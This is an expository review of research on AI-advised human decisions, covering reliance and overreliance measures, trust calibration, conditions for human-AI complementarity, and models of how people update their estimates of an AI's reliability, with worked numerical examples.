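# Can people learn when an AI advisor is wrong? Experiments on error patterns, trust calibration and joint accuracy

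## People deciding with an AI's advice

In an AI-advised decision, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Doctors reading scans, loan officers judging credit risk and border guards comparing a face with a passport photo all make such decisions, as does anyone who asks a chatbot a factual question and decides whether to believe the reply. The usual reason for involving both a person and an AI is that each may correct the other's mistakes. Researchers judge the result by joint accuracy, the share of AI-advised decisions that are correct.

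A person who follows all of an AI's recommendations is exactly as accurate as the AI. To do better, the person needs some sense of which recommendations to reject, since rejecting all of them would be the same as having no advice. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to find out whether people develop this sense as they work through many cases, and what helps them do so.

### The decision cycle

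In most of these experiments, participants see a series of cases on a screen. For each case, the AI recommends an answer and the participant decides. In some experiments, participants then see the right answer before the next case.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist reviewed 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The software estimated the likelihood of every finding and put a red triangle beside any at 60% or more. The radiologists could accept or reject these suggestions before moving on to the next X-ray. The researchers scored the answers against earlier readings of the same images by a panel of 10 to 13 experts, which a working clinic rarely has. They counted a finding as present if at least half the panel had seen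 it.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation, participants answered the question again, and only some of them then saw which answer was correct.

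Outcome feedback means showing people the correct answer after they decide. Other aids come with the recommendation. A confidence score is the AI's stated probability that the recommendation is correct. An explanation is information about why the AI made the recommendation, such as highlighted words or a list of the features that most influenced it. Researchers can also give users a behaviour description, which is a statement of how accurate the AI is on a named group of cases.

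### Answering before or after the advice

Reliance means following the AI's advice, overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. How well researchers can measure each of these depends on when the advice appears. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish four timings. The advice can appear with the case, after the person has answered, on request, or after a delay. Most laboratory studies use one of the first two.

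Psychologists call the answer-first format a judge-advisor system. In a typical trial, from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a participant read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their own confidence. The AI's prediction then appeared with a written explanation, and the participant predicted and rated again. Because the first answer is on record, the researcher can see every change of mind and check whether it helped. On a question with two possible answers, a disagreement between person and AI can end in four ways:

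| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Person's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Took good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measure how often people switch to the AI's advice when it is better than their own answer, and how often they keep their own answer when the advice is worse. Both rates are needed to tell whether people are distinguishing good advice from bad. For example, a participant might disagree with the AI 20 times, switching in 9 of the 12 cases where the AI is right and in 6 of the 8 where it is wrong. She follows both good and bad advice 75% of the time, so she isn't distinguishing between them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review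 of 22 experiments, criticize two popular measures, the share of decisions that agree with the AI and the share that people change after seeing its advice, because neither accounts for whether the advice was right.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that researchers can also use the first answer to calculate how well an ideal combination of the person's judgement and the AI's would have done, and then compare the real decisions with that benchmark.

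Showing the advice at once saves time and is closer to how many people use such software. The trouble is that agreement then becomes ambiguous, as Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, explain: the person may have deferred to the AI, or may have reached the same answer without it. Their way round this was to have people classify noisy images in alternating blocks, some with advice and some without. The unaided blocks gave an estimate of θ, a person's chance of getting a particular image right alone. If α is the chance that the person switches when their own answer differs from the AI's, then with correct advice the chance of a correct final answer is

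θ + (1 − θ)α.

If someone would be right 60% of the time alone and is right 80% of the time when the advice is correct, they must be switching in half of the disagreements (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). In a separate experiment where people answered first, their switching was similar to the model's estimates. The method gives only the probability of switching, so it can't show whether a given person changed their mind about a given image.

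The two formats also change how people behave. In the dog X-ray experiment, radiologists who saw the software's output from the start marked 71% of the findings it flagged, against 65% among those who had to commit to a diagnosis first. Overall agreement with the software was 91% against 89%, but those figures mean little because the software flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have agreed with it 89% of the time. On the findings where the experts' verdict was most dependable, radiologists who saw the output from the start were more accurate when the software was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few radiologists, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. More strikingly, those who had committed first changed just 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and they adopted the software's answer in only about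 5% of their disagreements with it.

Lay participants deferred to the AI far more readily in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026). They judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, they saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their first answer, and they then switched in 44% of cases. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between this condition and one that showed the advice immediately. Expertise may explain part of the contrast with the radiologists, and the procedure may explain some of it too, since the face-matching participants had to answer again after every conflict, whereas the radiologists had to reopen a diagnosis they had already finished.

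The same experiment shows why overreliance figures from the two formats are hard to compare. Overreliance made up 2.1% of decisions when participants saw the advice from the start, and 0.9% when they answered first, counting only cases where their first answer conflicted with the advice. In another 1.9% of answer-first decisions, participants made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice. These mistakes would have counted as overreliance if the advice had been shown from the start.

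### Trust and reliance

Trust differs from reliance, though writers often use the words interchangeably. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on autopilots, factory controls and other automatic systems, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. In this account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so a tired doctor could accept a recommendation she has little faith in.

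A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust scale followed the AI's advice more often, with a correlation of .425. But differences in stated trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following advice.

Jones and colleagues found a starker gap. In one condition of their first experiment, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and participants saw the correct answer after each. At the end they rated its reliability at 2.5 on a 7-point scale. Yet on the fifth question, where it always disagreed with them, they followed it 61% of the time. This must be partly because the researchers had picked a last question on which the participant had been especially unsure. In another experiment,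 where participants had answered the last question confidently and correctly, they followed the chatbot 21% of the time. People with no firm view may follow an advisor they distrust because they have nothing better to go on. But there were only two possible answers and the advisor had been wrong four times in a row, so the opposite answer was the better bet.

Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily in daily life. People's opinions of advice can also change without affecting their behaviour. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI advice, but relied on it just as much and were no less accurate.

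### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They call trust above the system's capability overtrust and trust below it distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who distrusted automatic controllers, rejected them and lost the benefits.

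Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if a system's performance ranges from excellent to useless and a person's trust barely changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A doctor with high functional specificity might trust a program's reading of fractures but doubt its reading of fluid on the lungs. One with high temporal specificity would grow wary as soon as the scanner began to malfunction.

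An invented example shows why resolution matters. A program reads 100 chest scans for pneumonia and gets 80% of them right. It is right on only half of the 40 scans from patients with old lung scarring, but on all of the other 60. Two doctors, Anna and Ben, use the program. Without it, each would be right on 70% of scans, whether or not the patient had scarring.

Anna knows only that the program is right 80% of the time, so every recommendation looks equally good to her. She is right 70% of the time on her own, so her best policy is to accept them all, which gets 80 of the 100 scans right. If she instead reasons that one recommendation in five must be wrong and reverses 20 at random, she can expect to get 64 right among the 80 she accepts and 4 among the 20 she reverses. That total of 68 is lower than the 70 she could expect working alone, even though she knows the program's accuracy exactly.

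Ben knows about the scarring, so he accepts the program's answer on the 60 clear scans, where it is always right, and uses his own judgement on the other 40, where he gets 28 right. His total of 88 is better than he or the program could manage alone, a result that researchers call complementarity. Both doctors would say the program is right 80% of the time, but they differ in their mental model, a person's own picture of when the AI is right and when it errs. Ben's model also has to distinguish the two kinds of scan by enough to change his decisions. If he had noticed that scarred scans were harder for the program but lowered his trust only from 82% to 77%, he would still have thought the program more reliable than his own 70% and accepted every answer, just like Anna.

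Benk and Sokol (2026) write in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers typically test trust calibration by making the AI more or less trustworthy and measuring how much people rely on it. This can show whether people rely more on a better AI, but not whether they rely on it when it is right, unless someone also compares their reliance on its correct and incorrect recommendations. Benk and Sokol also object more broadly that calibration presupposes a known correct answer, which many real decisions lack. A hiking app may be right that the left-hand path is shorter and still send the hiker into a storm without shelter. The experiments use questions with known correct answers, so their results apply most directly to decisions of that kind.

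### Who takes part

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Tejeda and colleagues recruited groups of 60 and 75 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks. Jones and colleagues used psychology undergraduates in their first experiment. For their fourth, they recruited people from the paid research panel Prolific for a session they expected to last about 40 minutes.

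Short sessions make it especially hard to test whether people learn where an AI fails, because people learn this from the AI's errors and a good AI makes few. The longer face-matching experiments gave each participant 160 pairs of faces. At 92.5% accuracy, the AI was wrong on 12 of them, and participants got no feedback to confirm which 12. If people fail to find a pattern under those conditions, that is weak evidence that a radiologist would fail to find one in her third year of using one AI system. Steyvers and Kumar note that researchers know little about how people's beliefs about an AI change over the long term.

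Novices also lack the subject knowledge an expert would use to spot a bad recommendation, and a wrong answer in the laboratory has few consequences for them. About a third of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI whose answers the experimenters had scripted. Steyvers and Kumar observe that real AI systems tend to agree with people to some degree, which includes making some of the same mistakes, and that scripted advice leaves this tendency out. Those shared mistakes are the hardest for a person to catch, so experiments with scripted advice may make catching an AI's errors look easier than it is.

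Experiments with professionals avoid some of these problems but tend to be small. Fogliato and colleagues invited 24 radiologists, 19 of whom finished, and estimated beforehand that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting the difference in agreement they were looking for.

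## When joint accuracy can exceed both partners

Ben, the doctor who knew that the program struggled with scarred lungs, got more scans right with its help than either he or the program could alone. He read scarred lungs better than the program did, and he could see which lungs were scarred. Complementarity generally requires that the person do better than the AI on some cases and be able to recognise those cases.

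Let h be the share of cases the person gets right alone, a the share the AI gets right alone, and j their joint accuracy. Complementarity means that j is greater than both h and a. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it in terms of error, requiring the pair's loss to be lower than either partner's loss alone. They also object that the definition ignores how big the gain is and what it takes to achieve. A person who is right 50% of the time and an AI that is right 52% of the time achieve complementarity if they reach 53% together, even if every decision takes twice as long.

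### The two conditions

Suppose that cases come in types the person can tell apart. Type i makes up a share pᵢ of all cases, and the person and the AI get shares hᵢ and aᵢ of them right. The person accepts most of the AI's answers but overrides it, giving her own answer instead, on a share oᵢ of the cases of each type. If she has no further clue about who is right within a type, then

j = a + Σ pᵢ oᵢ (hᵢ − aᵢ).

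Each override therefore changes her chance of being right by hᵢ − aᵢ. If the AI is at least as accurate as she is on every type, no override can raise that chance. If she is more accurate on some types, she gains only if she overrides often enough on those and rarely enough on the others. When she is more accurate than the AI overall, the same reasoning applies in reverse, and she has to know which of the AI's answers to accept.

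The following numbers are invented, and the rest of this section uses them.

| | Type A | Type B | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| AI alone | 95% | 55% | 79% |
| Person alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Person follows the AI on type A only | 95% | 75% | 87% |

Always following the AI gives 79%. Following it on type A and overriding it on type B gives 87%, which is 8 points better than the AI and 12 points better than the person. In practice she might not sort the cases perfectly. In percentage points, the formula becomes

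j = 79 + 8o_B − 12o_A,

where o_A and o_B are the shares of type A and type B cases on which she overrides. If she overrides on 60% of type B and 40% of type A, the gain and the loss are both 4.8 points, and she ends up at 79% again. She has noticed something true about the AI, and her decisions do reflect it, but she would have done just as well by accepting every answer.

Now suppose she were right on only 50% of type B cases. Overriding the AI on all of them would give 77%, less than the 79% from always following it. Even knowing the AI's error pattern exactly wouldn't help her, because the AI would still be right more often than she is on type B cases, at 55%. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove a more general version of this result for decisions that give some weight to each partner. Such decisions can beat both partners only if they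 give the person more weight where the algorithm's error rises further above its usual level than the person's does, so cases that are equally hard for both don't help.

The formula assumes that the final answer is one of the two original answers. With numerical estimates, people can also average the two, which doesn't require knowing which partner to believe. If the truth is 100, the AI's estimate is 90 and the person's is 110, the average is more accurate than either estimate.

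### The ceiling and shared mistakes

In the example, 87% is the highest accuracy anyone can reach by knowing only the type of each case. Someone who could pick the right partner on every case would fail only when both partners were wrong. If the partners' errors are independent within each type, both are wrong on 1.25% of type A cases (5% × 25%) and 11.25% of type B cases (45% × 25%), or 5.25% of all cases. The maximum accuracy is therefore about 95%. To get from 87% towards 95%, the person would need information beyond the type, such as a sense of when her own answer to a particular case is shaky.

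Shared mistakes lower this ceiling. If the person is wrong with probability e and the AI with probability f, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

ef + ρ√(e(1 − e)f(1 − f)).

A correlation of 0.3 within each type raises this chance to about 4% on type A and 18% on type B, and lowers the ceiling to about 90%. In the worst case, errors overlap as much as possible, so the person gets wrong every type A case that the AI does, and the AI gets wrong every type B case that she does. The ceiling is then exactly 87%, which the simple rule of following the AI on type A already achieves.

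How much real errors overlap depends on the task and the AI. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and several image-recognition networks classify 4,800 noisy images. People rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while the networks gave a probability for every possible label. The researchers fitted a statistical model to images with known answers to estimate how well each partner's confidence predicted accuracy and how strongly the two partners' judgements were correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

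The difference matters because a second opinion helps more when it is more independent of the first. In the model, combining two equally good partners raises the signal-to-noise ratio for the right label by a factor of √(2/(1 + ρ)), a gain of about 20% when the correlation ρ is 0.4 and 8% when it is 0.7. Pairs of one person and one network were often more accurate than two people or two networks, which is a harder test than beating a single person or a single network. A person paired with AlexNet, which had low accuracy on its own, did not always beat two people.

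These participants never saw the networks' answers, because the statistical model combined the two sets of judgements. The experiment therefore shows that the judgements together contained enough information for complementarity, but not whether a person could have extracted it. The formula also needs less from the person than an AI-advised decision does, because neither partner has to know anything about the other. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), which extends the approach to language models, lists two requirements: the partners must make different errors, and each must be more accurate when more confident.

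Language models may share more of people's mistakes in some tasks. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's predictions with language models' on forecasting and social-science questions and found that their errors were positively correlated. Prompting the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not always eliminate it. They also prove that positive correlation is a particular problem for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. If the errors were negatively correlated, she could safely give the AI's predictions a little weight even if she knew only that they carried some information. With positively correlated errors, she can be sure of benefiting only if the AI is good enough, or her own judgement poor enough, to make up for the correlation.

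### What experiments have found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the full set gave 370 comparisons. The paper put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

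On average, people with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Steyvers and Kumar point out that the first result is easy to achieve, because a person with a more accurate AI can improve just by following it every time.

That average combines two very different results. The combination beat both partners when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that one research team ran with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People were right on 81% of bird pictures alone and 90% with the AI. On hotel reviews, some of them fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still 4 points worse than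 if they had accepted all of its advice.

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which answer to trust when the AI disagrees with her. People's tendency to give their own answers some weight may also contribute, since a person made the final decision in over 95% of these systems. This tendency keeps the joint score close to the person's when the person is better at the task, but pulls it below the AI's when the AI is better. Whether people or the AI did better was not randomly assigned, so these results don't show that a worse AI would make a better partner.

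The split is discouraging for AI-advised decisions, because as AI improves, more tasks will fall on the side where the combination loses. Suppose that in the two-type example, a new version of the AI is right on 99% of type A cases and 70% of type B cases, or 87.4% overall, while the person stays at 75%. Overriding on type B alone now gives 89.4%, a gain of 2 points instead of 8. The gain is also easier to lose. A person who overrode the old AI on every type B case could also override it on two thirds of type A cases before losing the whole gain, but with the new AI, overriding on one type A case in seven is enough to cancel it. Once the AI is right on more than 75% of type B cases, the person can no longer improve accuracy by knowing the types.

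A person can help a highly accurate AI do better if they still outperform it on some recognisable group of cases. An AI could be right 95% of the time and still do badly on a rare disease that a specialist would spot. Correcting those errors would hardly change overall accuracy, but it could matter a great deal to the patients. Most of the pooled experiments used measures such as accuracy that do not weight errors by their consequences.

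The same three researchers repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for the papers, read them and extract the numbers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners (g = −0.35). The latter estimate shrinks to −0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded. The two meta-analyses cover different tasks and kinds of AI, so the drop from −0.23 to −0.35 is not evidence that the shortfall is growing over time. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether people added anything to the AI.

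### What the AI adds to what a person already knows

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, approach the same question through the information behind each partner's answer. They show that, for common ways of scoring errors, the improvement in a person's decisions from having AI advice equals

marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty.

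The marginal value of the AI's recommendation is what an ideal reasoner would gain by adding it to everything the person already knows. The penalty is what the person loses by using the recommendation less well than that ideal reasoner. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the person would decide better without the AI.

An AI's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it adds, because two partners can be very useful together even if each is almost useless alone. In one of their examples, a disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both examine the patient independently and both flag it, the chance is 83%.

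This depends on the doctor and the AI having separate evidence. If both reacted to the same smudge on the same X-ray, and the AI always flagged what the doctor flagged, its agreement would add no information and the chance of disease would still be 6.5%. A doctor who treated the two flags as independent would believe it was 83%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which people make it.

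To work out the consequences, they model a person estimating a quantity from a set of clues. The AI also has a set of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. They measure the quality of each partner's information by its precision, one divided by the variance of its errors. An ideal reasoner would discount the shared clues and would never do worse with the AI's estimate than without it. A person with correlation neglect counts the shared clues twice.

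Their formulas give these results when the person's own information is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. With 30% overlap, the person using the AI is more accurate than either alone until the AI's information is about 2.2 times as precise as hers, after which the AI does better alone. With 70% overlap, an AI whose information is less than 0.8 times as precise as hers makes her estimates worse. The combination is best only between 0.8 and 1.06, and beyond that the AI is better alone. Above 75% overlap, the combination is never best.

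The model gives another reason to expect complementarity to disappear as AI improves, if people keep using it in the same way. They may not, because a real person, unlike the one in the model, might learn that she and the AI tend to be wrong together, though nothing prompts her to check when they agree. Amin and colleagues leave such learning to future work. They also have no measurements of overlap in any real occupation, so the thresholds show how the forces interact but not whether radiologists, for instance, have already passed them.

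### Telling pattern learning from a shift in trust

If people's decisions improve with practice, they may have learned where the AI fails, or they may only have changed how much they trust it overall. Joint accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. Someone who starts out ignoring a good AI can become much more accurate by trusting it more, without learning anything about its error pattern.

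It is more informative to compare how often people follow the advisor in disagreements where it is right with how often they follow it in disagreements where it is wrong (overreliance). A general change in trust moves both rates in the same direction, while learning to tell right advice from wrong widens the gap between them.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and co-authors go further and calculate how much accuracy each kind of mistake costs. They start from the reliance level γ, the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer, and define four scores:

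- R₀, the baseline, is the better of always following the AI and never following it.
- R, the benchmark, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how it relates to each partner's accuracy.
- B is the score the person actually achieves.
- Rᵐ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI in the same share γ of disagreements as the person does, but chooses the best disagreements in which to do so.

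The most that anyone can gain from combining the two partners is Δ = R − R₀. The person's shortfall from the benchmark then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose the two-type example has 2,000 yes-or-no cases, with errors independent within each type. The person and the AI are both right on 1,185 cases and both wrong on 105. They disagree on the other 710. The AI is right in 285 of the 330 type A disagreements, but in only 110 of the 380 type B disagreements. The baseline is 79%, the benchmark is 87%, and Δ is 8 points. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in all 330 type A disagreements and no others, so the ideal reliance level is 330 ÷ 710, or 46%.

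| How the person handles disagreements | Reliance on right advice | Overreliance | Joint accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 79.0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Follows it 80% of the time on both types | 80% | 80% | 78.2% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Follows it 46% of the time on both types | 46% | 46% | 76.9% | 0 | 1.27 |
| Follows it 90% of the time on A, 50% on B | 79% | 56% | 81.8% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
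| Always follows it on A, never on B | 72% | 14% | 87.0% | 0 | 0 |

The person who follows the AI in 80% of disagreements, whatever the type, follows it 568 times. Someone choosing the best 568 would follow it in all 330 disagreements on type A and would need another 238 on type B, scoring 82.0%. The person therefore loses 5.0 points by following the AI too often and another 3.8 by following it on the wrong cases. Dividing by 8 gives the losses in the table.

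Suppose a warning about AI errors then makes her more cautious, and she follows the AI's advice only 46% of the time. Her overreliance falls from 80% to 46%, and her reliance level is now ideal. But her acceptance of right advice falls by just as much, so her joint accuracy drops from 78.2% to 76.9%. If she had instead learned part of the error pattern, as in the fourth row, her overreliance would have fallen to 56% while her reliance on right advice barely changed.

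Someone who always follows the AI has a discrimination loss of zero, even if she can't tell the types apart, because a person who accepts everything has no choice about what to accept. A low discrimination loss is therefore meaningful only when the person accepts some advice and rejects some. A gap between the two reliance rates also doesn't prove that a person has learned the AI's error pattern, since she may know her own weaknesses and defer to the AI whenever she feels unsure. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination loss can come from misjudging either partner. To show that people have learned about the AI, an experiment has to compare reliance on the types where the AI is strong with reliance on those where it is weak, ideally with a control group whose AI has no such pattern.

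The size of the losses also depends on what the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. When every case is a different piece of text, there is no obvious way to sort cases into types. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated each case as its own type, so their ideal decision-maker picked the right partner every time. In the two-type example, this would raise the benchmark from 87% to 95%, and even someone who used the types perfectly would appear to have lost 8 points. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases together, but the exact losses are less certain than the formulas make them look.

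They re-analysed three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had found complementarity, and suspected that overreliance had stopped explanations from improving it further. People did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, so persuading them to trust the AI less in general would hardly have helped.

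In the second experiment, on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their judgements, so no training could have produced much complementarity. In the third, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw it at once, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall use of the AI closer to the right level without helping them tell good advice from bad.

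### What participants could have known

Even the best measure can mislead if participants lacked the information they needed. Someone in the two-type example who knows only that the AI is right 79% of the time is in Anna's position and does best to accept all its advice, including the wrong advice. A researcher who scores her against the correct answers will report 100% overreliance, even though she made no mistake with the information she had. Even the ideal decision-maker who knows the types follows wrong advice in 45 type A disagreements, because nothing distinguishes those cases in advance.

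Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if an ideal participant could have worked out a better one. They checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which used tasks with right answers. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best response, and 3 of those did so only in some conditions.

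They give the example of people deciding whether to book a flight with help from an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. If half of all flights are late and the AI is equally good at recognising late and on-time ones, a prediction of "delayed" is right 80% of the time. If only one flight in ten is late, the same prediction is right 31% of the time, and a sensible traveller would book anyway. Participants can't know how to respond to the advice without knowing how often flights are late.

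Other studies gave participants wrong information. Some told people how accurate the AI had been in earlier tests, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. In 14 of the 39 studies, participants also earned the same amount however well they decided, and only 7 studies clearly paid people by the same scoring rule used to judge their decisions.

Experiments can supply the missing information by showing participants the right answer after each case. But Hullman and colleagues warn that people can learn little from any single case, so such experiments need many of them. In the two-type example, a participant has to work through about 25 cases to see 10 of type B. Although the AI is right on only 55% of type B cases in the long run, there is a 10% chance that it will be right on at least 8 of those 10. One participant in ten would therefore have good reason to think, wrongly,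 that the AI was better than she was on type B cases.

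## Learning how often the AI is right

An AI's average reliability is a single number, so it should be one of the easiest things to learn about the AI. A person who sees the right answer after each case only has to keep a running estimate of how often the AI is right. Many experiments on how people learn about an AI measure only this estimate or a general rating of trust.

### Two ways to update an estimate

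The Bayesian approach treats a person's starting belief as if it came from cases she had already seen. If her starting estimate is p₀ and she holds it as firmly as if it rested on S earlier cases, then after c right answers and f wrong ones her estimate should be

(S × p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f).

Statisticians call this the Beta-Bernoulli update, and S is the prior strength. Psychologists often use a simpler formula, the delta rule:

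new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error.

The prediction error is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the old estimate.

Suppose the estimate of the AI's accuracy is 0.90 and the AI makes an error. With a prior strength of 10, the Bayesian estimate falls to 9 ÷ 11, or about 0.82. With a learning rate of 0.2, the delta rule gives 0.90 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.90) = 0.72.

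The size of this first drop depends on the numbers chosen, and a delta rule with a learning rate of 1/11 would also have given 0.82. After that, the Bayesian update works like a delta rule whose learning rate shrinks from 1/11 on the first case to 1/20 on the tenth and 1/110 on the hundredth. All cases count equally, so their order doesn't matter. The delta rule keeps its learning rate fixed, which gives recent cases more weight. If the AI gets nine of the first ten cases right, the Bayesian estimate is 0.90 wherever the error fell, while the delta rule gives 0.96 if the error came first and 0.79 if it came last.

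Giving recent cases more weight helps if the AI's accuracy changes. Suppose it is right 90% of the time for 100 cases and then only 50% of the time, perhaps because a hospital has bought a new scanner. Twenty cases after the change, the Bayesian estimate will still be about 84%, while the delta rule's estimate will have fallen to about 50% on average. But even if the AI's accuracy stays at 90%, the delta rule's estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

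### Tracking an aid that changes without warning

To find out which rule describes people best, *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland and colleagues, 2024) fitted several models to data from three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. The 240 participants were students at the University of Western Australia. They sorted ships on a simulated surveillance display into six types, then saw an automated aid's answer and accepted or rejected it. After seeing the right answer, they estimated the probability that the aid would be right about the next ship.

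The aid's reliability shifted several times in some groups, and nobody warned the participants. In the first experiment, the aid was right on either 90% or 60% of the first 40 ships, and on 75% after that. In the second, its reliability stayed at 75% for one group and alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships for two others. In the third, its reliability dropped from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then recovered.

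Participants' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind each shift and did not fully catch up. Their estimates also depended heavily on whether the aid's latest answer had been right (a recency effect). But an error made the next answer slightly more likely to be right, because each block of eight or ten ships contained a fixed number of errors. Participants had no way of knowing this, and outside the laboratory a run of errors can be the first sign that something has broken.

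An ordinary delta rule cannot easily produce both the lag and the recency effect. A learning rate high enough to produce the jump after each answer would also make the estimate catch up with a shift much faster than people did. Strickland and colleagues got a better fit from a two-kernel delta rule, in which a person keeps two running estimates, one with a low learning rate and one with a high learning rate. Both start at the same value and update after each case. The person answers with the slow estimate unless the gap between the two exceeds a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed. She then answers with the fast one.

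The table follows one person through three cases. The learning rates (0.03 and 0.35) and the threshold (31 points) are the averages the researchers estimated for the group whose aid began at 90%. The starting estimate and the outcomes are invented.

| Aid's answer | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap in points | Stated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| Wrong | 87% | 59% | 29 | 87% |
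| Wrong | 85% | 38% | 47 | 38% |
| Right | 85% | 60% | 25 | 85% |

A user might keep trusting an AI aid after one error, lose trust after two in a row, and regain nearly all of it after a single right answer. This user would probably reject the aid's next answer after the second error, even if the aid was still right 90% of the time and the two errors were just bad luck.

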